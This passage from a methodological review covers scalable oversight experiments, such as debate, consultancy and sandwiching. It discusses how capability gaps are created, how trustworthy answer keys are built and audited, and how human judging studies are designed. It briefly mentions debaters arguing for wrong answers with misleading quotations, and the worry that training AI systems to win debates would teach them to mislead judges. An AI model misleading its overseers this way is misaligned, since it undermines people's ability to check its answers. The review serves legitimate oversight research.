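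### Tools, reasoning steps and smaller models

Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should reproduce gaps in various abilities, not only in information, because superhuman systems will probably also differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity.

One option is to give a tool to the model but not to its overseer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) let the debaters, but not the judge, use a calculator on school mathematics problems. This imitates a system that has tools its overseers lack. The gap is narrow, and it disappears if the judge can do the arithmetic unaided.

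Another way is to let the model reason at length while the overseer has to answer immediately. This imitates a system that can think through a problem more thoroughly than anyone checking it. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debaters could reason privately, while judges by default answered without reasoning first. But when the researchers let the judges reason too, the judges' accuracy stayed about the same or fell, so withholding reasoning was not a reliable handicap. The researchers suspect that weaker judges who worked through a question themselves paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

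Using a small model to oversee a large one makes the overseer worse at many things at once. This is cheap and comes closest to a general difference in ability, but the size of the gap is hard to get right. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of GPT-4 on several question sets, including MMLU, and found that it did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments to benefit. Yet when GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it usually did worse than when it answered the questions directly. A judge that can see the whole question can also ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, which isn't possible when the story is hidden.

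Another drawback of MMLU was that models assigned to defend a wrong answer often conceded or admitted to errors in their own argument, which made the judge's task too easy. They conceded less often on QuALITY, where they could pick misleading quotations from a long story. This is one reason so much of the evidence on debate comes from this one dataset.

### Checking that the gap exists

To check whether an experiment has the intended capability gap, researchers can measure the overseers' accuracy alone, the model's accuracy alone, and the overseers' accuracy with full access to whatever they otherwise lack. Overseers have little to gain from the model if they already do well alone or if the model does badly. Their accuracy with full access shows how much improvement is possible.

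When a hidden text contains everything needed to choose between two answers, an unaided overseer should score about 50%. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges gave initial probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, as expected. The human judges of Khan and colleagues scored 60% without any help, so the wording of the questions and answers probably contained clues to the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues included one set of questions, BoolQ, that judges may be able to answer without the article, so hiding it may not create a gap.

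Full access to a text doesn't guarantee a perfect score. Michael and colleagues put their ceiling at 92.5% because debaters who had read the story sometimes thought the official answer was arguable or wrong. When a text is hidden, a large gain over the unaided overseer is also weak evidence that a protocol works. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who watches a debate receives more information than one who sees only the question, so almost any protocol should produce some improvement.

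Researchers usually measure the gap between two models by comparing how many problems each can solve, but Elasky and colleagues found that this can be misleading. In their version of debate, a large model proposes an answer, a critic (another copy of the large model) agrees or disagrees, and a smaller model judges whether the answer is right. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. These are their results on programming problems.

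| Large model and judge | Problems solved by each alone (%) | Gap (points) | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 and 65.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 and 59.0 | 8.7 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2 and 52.0 | 13.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving problems, and the pair with the largest gap gained nothing from debate. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the second pair, the critic was the better programmer but slightly worse than the judge at recognising right and wrong answers. The study had only five pairs, including two on logic puzzles, so this is a hypothesis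 with some support. Still, it makes sense to measure the gap in the ability the protocol uses, which in debate is judging an answer.

### When models catch up with the experts

In many fields, the natural gap between models and experts has closed. Khan and colleagues reported in early 2024 that GPT-4 scored less than 40% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by specialists, and that debaters knew too little to argue the answers persuasively. By May 2026, Elasky and colleagues described leading models as rivalling the best humans in fields where a program can check the answer. When they looked for tasks for their own experiment, they found that most available benchmarks were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answers.

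Gaps between models can also close. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics and used judges they considered weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. But the five commercial judges already answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading any debate, presumably because the facts were in their training data. This left little room for debate to improve their accuracy, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%.

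Designers can respond by handicapping the overseer further. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to start from a false belief about the topic, which lowered accuracy across judges with true and false beliefs to about 50%. Reading debates then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its false belief may have found the arguments unpersuasive, or may have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

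The alternative is to find harder tasks. Elasky and colleagues took their logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5%, even though nothing was hidden from the judge. But this kind of gap closes when the next small model catches up. Puzzles with a single right answer are also very different from the fuzzy tasks that Cotra wanted to study.

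Hiding a text from the judge creates a gap that is more likely to last as models improve, because a judge can't work out what happens in a story it hasn't read, however well it reasons. But a model judge may have read the story in training. The QuALITY stories used in these debates are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably already seen them. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model judge's 48% accuracy without help suggests that it couldn't use any such memory, but anyone repeating the experiment with a newer model would have to check again.

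## Building hard question sets with trustworthy answers

Hiding a text from overseers creates a gap in information. To study gaps in expertise, researchers need questions that the overseers can't find the answers to without the model. They also need a correct answer key, since they use it to judge whether the overseers succeeded. These requirements conflict because a question that a clever person can't answer with a search engine will usually be too hard for the researchers as well, so they have to rely on experts to check the key.

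### GPQA and QuALITY

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), published by Rein and colleagues in 2023, is the best-known attempt to meet both demands. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option questions in their own fields. A second expert answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and another expert answered the revised version. Skilled people from outside the field then tried to answer it with unrestricted web access.

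*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results for all 448 questions. The outsiders spent an average of over 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. If they guessed randomly whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only about 12% of the answers. Experts in the field got 65% right, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes the experts identified in retrospect.

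The experts who were supposed to confirm GPQA's answer key scored low against it. When an expert disagrees with a question's writer, either may be wrong. Rein and colleagues therefore selected GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions on which both experts agreed with the key and most non-experts did not. Most later work uses this subset.

Choosing questions this way makes the answer key more reliable but biases the human scores. The experts are right about every Diamond question because the researchers left out the ones they got wrong. The outsiders look worse than they are because some of them were unlucky on these questions. A fair score requires people whose answers weren't used to choose the questions. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people recruited online answered 38.3% of 88 Diamond questions correctly on their own and 44.3% by majority vote, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5-mini.

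*QuALITY*, the reading test used in many of the debate experiments, relies on a time limit, whereas GPQA relies on expertise. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and wrote ten four-option questions about each. For each question, five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, then five seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text at their own pace, answered the question, and judged whether it had a single best answer.

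The researchers combined the unhurried readers' answers with the writer's own. They kept a question if more than half of these answers agreed and most readers found it answerable and unambiguous. This left 6,737 of the original 7,620 questions. About half of these count as hard, meaning most of the hurried readers got them wrong. Writers earned a bonus for hard questions. Each question kept cost $9.10, including money spent on the discarded ones.

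Pang and colleagues measured human accuracy using people who had not helped set the answer key. Their majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Individual readers were also slightly less likely to call a hard question answerable and unambiguous (92.8%, against 95.1% for easy ones). Questions can be hard because they are subtle or because they are flawed, so filtering for difficulty increases the share of both kinds.

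QuALITY is cheap to build because any careful reader can help set the answer key. But its difficulty filter shows only that most people can't find the answer in 45 seconds. When Parrish and colleagues gave crowd workers 90 seconds, they got about two thirds of the questions right, so anyone who needs a wide gap between time-limited and careful readers has to hide the text or set a much shorter limit.

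### Where the answers come from

Professional exams come with official answers, and examiners have good reason to get them right. *JFinBench* (2026) uses recent Japanese financial certification exams, including those for accountants, and can be extended as new exams appear. Some of its errors came from the software that copied the questions, which sometimes mistook numbered statements within a question for the answer options or left "continued on the next page" in the middle of the text. Human checkers had to catch these errors. Exam keys are also usually public, and they cover only what a profession has already agreed on.

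A panel of experts can write questions about anything, including matters no exam covers, but experts disagree. Their agreement can also mislead, because experts with the same training may share a mistake and because pay can encourage people to agree. QuALITY's untimed readers earned 50 cents extra for each question on which they sided with the majority, which rewards guessing what others will say as well as reading carefully.

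If the overseers can't see the source text, anyone who has read it can write the answer key. This is the easiest kind of ground truth to get, but it has the same limits as the hidden-text experiments on QuALITY, where the judges lacked facts rather than skill.

A computer can check a proposed solution to a programming problem by running it. *ODSA* (2026), for example, uses problems from online programming contests and counts a program as correct if and only if it passes the tests that come with the problem. These grades can be wrong, because the tests may miss a bug or the grading setup may fail correct code. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, had to change how it graded one coding test so that slow but correct programs no longer counted as failures.

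Programs can also compute the answers to mathematics problems. *VeRA* (2026) does this, but adds two checks because a program can run without errors and still solve a different problem from the one in the text. One check is an audit by experts. In the other, a model is shown the program's answer twice and slightly altered answers three times, in random order, and must judge whether each is right. On 50 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a pass mark of four out of five let through one bad answer and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five let through no bad answers but rejected fourteen good ones. The researchers chose four and relied on the expert audit to catch any bad answers that passed.

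A proof checker such as Lean gives the most reliable ground truth. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so no expert has to read the proof. In principle, this lets researchers use sandwiching on mathematics that experts can't judge. Overseers would read an argument in ordinary prose and decide whether to believe it, and the researchers would compare their decisions with the checker's result.

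The remaining risk is that the formal statement omits a condition or defines a term slightly differently from the prose, so the checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Failing to find a formal proof doesn't show that a claim is false, so a good set also needs formal disproofs. Most of what people want to oversee, such as medical advice or a research plan, has no formal statement.

### Knowing where the error is

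An overseer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. If a question asks only whether a proof is correct, someone who objects to a valid step in a bad proof gets full marks, although the same habit would lead them to reject sound proofs too. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers five groups of data that record the error itself, in subjects including medicine, surgery, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban. Each question comes with one or more long solutions or arguments. In most of the data, experts have recorded what the errors are or where they occur in the flawed ones.

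The errors in one medical set are mistakes that models made on their own when answering exam questions. For the science set, which builds on GPQA Diamond, experts wrote or reworked flawed solutions. They were told to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert who had time to look up formulas online and check the arithmetic.

Recchia and colleagues tested models in two ways. In the "match" task, a model only had to say whether a solution was correct or flawed. In error grading, it also had to identify the same error as the experts, and a version of Claude judged whether the two descriptions agreed. On the GPQA solutions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini on the match task but was worse than both at finding the error, a difference that a yes-or-no score would not have shown.

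In the hardest test, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of these arguments, and human experts in 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments for the right verdict, which suggests that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong. In oversight, a model might give a correct answer with a false explanation, and the overseer might then rely on that explanation elsewhere.

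But low expert scores also raise doubts about the annotations. In the medical set, a single clinician identified only 34.4% of the errors that a group of clinicians had recorded, while the best model identified 80.4%. For the science set, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each flawed solution alongside the correct one and asked for the first error. Its answer matched the experts' on only 78.5% of the flawed solutions. A long argument can contain several errors, or one error that people would describe differently. The method works best on short solutions with a single planted mistake, which may least resemble the work of a model that is trying to mislead.

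### What wrong labels do

Suppose that an overseer answers yes-or-no questions with true accuracy *a*, and that a share *e* of the labels in the key are wrong. If the wrong labels fall independently of the overseer's own mistakes, the overseer scores either by being right where the label is right or by being wrong where the label is wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

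With *e* at 5%, a perfect method scores 95%, and a method that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%. The true difference between any two methods is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so a gap of 5 points is measured as 4.5.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula for human checkers who make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. If they accept a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *α* of the incorrect ones, a model with true accuracy *θ* gets a measured accuracy of

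*r* = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives (*r* − *α*)/(*s* − *α*), so researchers who know both rates can calculate the true accuracy. To learn the rates, they need a better answer key for at least part of the set. Adding more questions of the same quality only makes the wrong figure more precise.

Even a drop of a few points matters in a sandwiching experiment, because wrong labels mostly distort which of the model's answers count as mistakes, and the experiment tests whether people catch those mistakes. The table applies the same formula to the model, with 5% of the labels wrong.

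| Model's true accuracy (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Share of its apparent mistakes that are really errors in the key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 72.5 | 14 |
| 90 | 86.0 | 32 |
| 95 | 90.5 | 50 |
| 99 | 94.1 | 84 |

When a model is right 75% of the time, as in the experiments in *Confirmation bias*, about one in seven of its apparent mistakes is really an error in the answer key. When a model is right 95% of the time, half of them are. On these questions, people who sensibly stick with the model's answer count as having been fooled, and people who wrongly talk themselves out of it count as good overseers. In a debate, the debater whom the researchers assign to the "true" answer is arguing for a false one. An answer key that was good enough for testing a 2022 chatbot may therefore be useless for a better model.

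It is also optimistic to assume that non-experts' errors are independent of errors in the answer key. If an expert wrote down the wrong answer because of a common misconception, non-experts are likely to choose it too and be marked correct. On questions with more than two options, the arithmetic changes a little, because someone who is wrong matches a wrong label only by choosing the same wrong answer.

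### What audits have found

Error rates of about 5% are realistic even for careful work. Experts who reviewed GPQA Diamond for Recchia's team disagreed with the question writers seriously enough to mark seven of the 198 questions as unreliable, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), the extended version of the paper. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt. Researchers have also rechecked MMLU, the exam questions from the 2022 trial. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the result, MMLU-Redux, as 3,000 questions from 30 subjects that people re-annotated by hand to remove the original errors.

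Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how searching for hard questions can fill a set with errors. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that leading models could not answer. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, a question went to human review only if several models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed.

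But a question with a wrong key also passes, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and the models made none of the same mistakes, all 3,500 of those questions would have passed, and they would have made up 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. The 5% is invented, but any filter of this kind raises the share of wrong keys in the same way.

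The reviewers all had graduate degrees in their field and removed many bad questions. But they did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, even though the questions were meant to be among the hardest in the world. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), an independent review that closely examined 99 physics questions, found a similar rate, with 16 having an incorrect or physically impossible answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. For instance, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depends on the largest number of load cycles considered, and the answer key uses ten million, although one million is just as standard.

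Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so these counts don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. When the researchers re-scored models on the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4% to 48.2%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and overtook Gemini, so the errors had affected the comparison between models as well as their scores.

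Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. Test-takers had to say how often the target accepts a proposal when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but the question writer may have had real hardware in mind.

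A more general worry is that the auditors used leading models to help find suspicious questions, which may have biased the cleaned set towards the models' answers. An expert still made the final decision, but questions on which the models disagreed with the key got more scrutiny than those on which they agreed. Such a bias would be a problem for oversight research, which needs questions where the key is right and the models are confidently wrong.

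Purely statistical audits have the same difficulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks questions by how strongly the pattern of models' answers suggests a mistake in the key. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed. On those six, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models converged on one option that the key marks as wrong. A mistake in the key would produce this pattern, but so would a correct key and a convincing wrong option. The study treats GPQA's keys as correct because people without the relevant expertise can't tell which explanation is right.

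In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues ran into this problem with a model at the level of the experts. They used 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. Several of its answers had first counted as wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. If researchers recheck only the questions where the model disagrees with the answer key, corrections can raise the model's score but hardly ever lower it, and any mistakes the model shares with the expert stay in the key. Rechecking a random sample of the questions where they agree would show how common these shared mistakes are.

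HLE's makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis lists as 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. When the firm announced its new index in October 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. Other researchers use only the questions that Zhai and colleagues approved without changes. After dropping those with images, *ODSA* had 575 left and sampled 50. An accurate answer key matters a good deal, but with 50 questions, chance alone can move a score by several points, as much as the errors did.

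### How long a question set lasts

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 got 39% of the Diamond questions right. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the set from its index because the best models' scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between them. Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on its Tier 4 was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

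HLE is also approaching its ceiling. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If 15% to 18% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score between 82% and 85%, so there may be only about ten points left to gain. Scale Labs calls this limit the "noise ceiling" and points researchers to HLE-Rolling, a version that the Center for AI Safety keeps correcting. Its September 17, 2026 release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. Anyone comparing two experiments on a changing set like this has to check that both used the same release.

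The questions may also appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. In an ordinary test, this inflates the score. In a sandwiching experiment, a model that has memorised an answer still has information the overseer lacks, but may be unable to explain why the answer is right. The overseer therefore learns little from it about how to question a model that worked the answer out. If the overseer is a weaker model, it may have memorised the answer too, which would remove the knowledge gap between them.

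Keeping questions private delays this. By September 2026, private test material made up 40% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index, twice as much as in the previous version. Fresh questions also help, but researchers have to keep collecting them. The contest problems in ODSA come from a collection designed to be updated regularly. But the release it used in November 2026 covers contests only up to April 2025, so the newest problem was about a year and a half old.

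The requirement that overseers can't find the answer alone has become harder to apply for another reason. When GPQA's non-experts searched the web in 2023, they mostly found pages that people had written. Search engines now often put an AI's answer above the links, so a person with "unrestricted web access" also has a model's help, and their score no longer shows what people can do alone. If that model is as good as the one in the experiment, there is no gap between overseer and model left to study.

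Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used models to screen for questions whose answers could be found by searching. It flagged questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without it. People then inspected each flagged question and removed those whose answers were easy to find. However, the check depended on the search tools of early 2025, and the public questions have been online with their answers ever since.

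*Confirmation bias* told participants not to use AI, but researchers can't easily enforce this rule when people work at home. Supervised rooms and fixed collections of documents are more secure but cost more. Researchers can also ask about events that haven't happened yet, so that nobody can look up the answers, but then they have to wait to learn the answers themselves.

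## Running the human studies

The result of an oversight experiment depends on the people in it, even when the questions are good and the answer key is correct. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made this point about debate. A judge who can follow arguments but couldn't have come up with them may reach better answers with the debaters' help. But if the judge accepts anything that fits an existing prejudice, debaters can win by appealing to that prejudice, so training AI systems to win would teach them to mislead. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability. They didn't know whether people are above it, and they thought the only way to find out was to run experiments.

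Language models could not yet debate in ordinary language, so researchers proposed using people as debaters as well as judges. In one prototype, two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it to a judge who couldn't see it. Each player could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest player usually won, but a judge could spoil the game by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to invent details that fast, but an AI system might not. In another informal trial, specialists debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge believed the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

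### Recruiting and training participants

If researchers exclude people for hidden expertise after seeing their scores, as in the 2022 trial, readers may suspect that the exclusions shaped the result. It is safer to test everyone on similar questions and set the cut-off before the study begins. Researchers can also check for expertise by asking for an answer before offering any help. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people were initially 55% accurate, which confirmed that few of them knew the material.

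Some studies screen for other traits. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wanted judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants, and ended up with 68 judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

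Researchers may also select the best judges. Irving and Askell think this is legitimate because the aim is to get good judgements, not to describe the average person. They cite forecasting research that found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years. But selection can bias the pool of judges, and someone who judges medical arguments well may judge legal ones poorly.

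Most studies give participants only a short tutorial. Jain and colleagues made people answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly before they could start checking facts. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, propose but do not test a stricter procedure for people who rate summaries. Raters would practise on deliberately tricky examples, with feedback after each, until they had rated at least ten to within one point of the experts on a six-point scale. During the real work, researchers would mix in summaries that experts had already rated, to catch anyone who had stopped paying attention.

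Practice can improve raters' accuracy more than the assistance being tested. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences where the fact-checking AI was least confident rose from 67.3% to 74.1% between two rounds. No form of AI assistance in the earlier round raised accuracy by that much.

### Pay and feedback

Researchers often pay for accuracy, hoping people will think harder and defer less. Jain and colleagues tested this by doubling the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters' accuracy barely changed, at 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much with or without the bonus. Many raters may have thought the 80% target was out of reach, so a payment for each correct answer might have worked better. But paying this way also gives people who work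 at home more reason to cheat.

Revealing the correct answer after each question, as in the 2022 trial, helps participants learn when to trust the model but removes much of the difficulty of overseeing it. A reasonable compromise is to give feedback during practice and withhold it during the scored part. Researchers can still pay bonuses at the end without revealing which answers were right.

### One condition or several

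If the same people try two oversight methods, differences in ability between people largely cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. But they carry what they learned from one method to the other. Carro and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant a single debate or consultancy. Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten groups, one for each condition.

Rahman and colleagues had all 68 judges do consultancy first. They then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges were 70.1% accurate after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, but the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. Judges' initial answers were only slightly more accurate before the debates than before the consultancies (63.2% against 61.4%), so the debate judges didn't simply know more about COVID-19. They may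 still have been better at questioning an AI, which an initial answer wouldn't show. Starting a random half of the judges with debate, and keeping all of them for both methods, would have avoided the problem.

### Keeping out other AI tools

There is little evidence on how often participants secretly use another chatbot. *Confirmation bias* examined the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer from the model and found one participant who had broken the rules by asking an outside source. That is a minimum, since people who cheat have little reason to leave a trace.

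When participants work at home, researchers can choose questions about a text that participants can't find online, or ask them afterwards whether they had outside help and promise that an honest answer won't affect their pay. Researchers can also put the same questions to popular chatbots. If supposedly unaided participants make the same unusual mistakes as one of these chatbots, some of them probably used it.

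### How often the model is wrong

Consultancy uses right and wrong answers equally often, so researchers have as many chances to see people resist a wrong answer as accept a right one. But as *Confirmation bias* points out, this even split means consultancy can't test whether people will trust a model just because it is usually right.

Rahman and colleagues' results show how much this choice matters. When the figures in their breakdown are combined, judges finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it and about 37% when the consultant argued against it. Suppose judges behaved the same way with consultants who were right more often.

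| Consultant is right (%) | Judges' accuracy (%) | Accuracy from always agreeing with the consultant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 75 | 72 | 75 |
| 90 | 79 | 90 |

If judges behave the same way in both cases, they look useful when the consultant is right half the time and harmful when it is right 90% of the time. Real judges would probably, and sensibly, defer more to a more reliable consultant. They can only do this if they know how reliable the consultant is, so a study has to report both the true error rate and what judges were told about it.

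An experiment with a realistic error rate needs many judgements. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, only about 50 of every 1,000 judgements involve a mistake to catch. Researchers can include a higher proportion of the model's mistakes, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

General warnings may not be enough to make people careful. Jain and colleagues told raters that the assistant was still learning and could be wrong, and repeated the warning beside its output. Many raters followed its wrong verdicts anyway.

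### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If participants see the model's answer first and adopt it, both biases favour keeping it, and researchers can't tell them apart. If participants first record their own answer and it differs from the model's, automation bias favours the model's answer and confirmation bias favours their own.

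Rahman and colleagues used this design with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The judges marked a claim true or false and gave their confidence, then answered again after three rounds with either one consultant or two opposing debaters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each method produced 448 usable sessions. These are the judges' accuracies in percent.

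| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Adjusting for the different starting points reduces debate's advantage over consultancy from 10.1 points to 8.3. Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Consultancy also made sceptics more accurate, but it made mainstream judges less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference in accuracy between the two methods after the sessions was not statistically significant.

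When a consultant argued for a false answer against a judge who had started out right, the judge gave up the right answer in about half of the sessions. Mainstream judges did so in 60% of these sessions and sceptics in 39%. When a consultant supported a judge's own wrong answer, the judge kept it 81% of the time. Giving up a right answer looks like automation bias, and keeping a wrong one looks like confirmation bias, but no control group reconsidered the claims without an AI. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, and a good argument can persuade someone who doesn't especially trust machines.

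Recording an answer can also change how people use the model. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people over-relied on an AI less when they had to decide before seeing its advice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, suggest trying this in oversight, after finding that assisted people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including transcripts of possible deception and plans for unsafe actions. On items that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, the majority of three unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time. When raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order, the majority was right 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove the assistance caused the drop.

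Most users don't write down their own view before asking a chatbot, so studies that require this step may underestimate how much people defer in practice. Researchers could measure the effect by asking only a random half of participants for an initial answer.

### Which parts of the AI's output to show

The ten groups in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues averaged 72 people. One group worked unaided. Each of the other nine saw either a different selection from the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the groups on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident.

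| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | – | – |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 (implied by the other figures) |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9 | – | – |

The 67.3% for unaided raters comes from the paper's statistical appendix. A figure caption gives 69.3%, but the accuracies for right and wrong verdicts fit the lower number. With that number, the gain from quotations is six points instead of four.

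Of the nine versions, only the quotations without a verdict both helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The opposing outputs neither helped nor misled people significantly. They contained twice as much text as the next longest version, so raters may have stopped reading. The model also had no training in arguing for both sides, so this result is weak evidence against debate.

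The result for quotations is less secure than it looks, because nine groups were each compared with the unaided group. Its *p*-value was 0.023, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if quotations had no effect. With nine independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 37%, and a strict correction would require a *p*-value below about 0.006.

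### How many people a study needs

Suppose that researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% by comparing two separate groups. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of independent judgements in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

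The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many judgements.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, since a careful person tends to do well on many questions. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike one person's results are than those of different people. If it is 0.05 and everyone makes ten judgements, the researchers must multiply the number by

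1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45.

This gives about 1,800 judgements from about 180 people in each group.

The table applies the same method to actual studies. It assumes the same correlation, accuracy of 70% to 75%, and a comparison between separate groups, so the last two columns are rough.

| | People per group | Judgements per group | Equivalent independent judgements | Difference detectable with 80% power (points) |
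|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 180 | 1,800 | 1,240 | 5 |
| Bowman and colleagues, each task | 4 | 400 | 67 | 22 |
| *Confirmation bias*, with or without opposing arguments | 96 | 384 | 330 | 10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51 to 68 | 448 | 320 to 350 | 10 |
| Jain and colleagues, low-confidence sentences | about 72 | about 1,200 | 670 | 7 |
| Carro and colleagues | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 | 18 |

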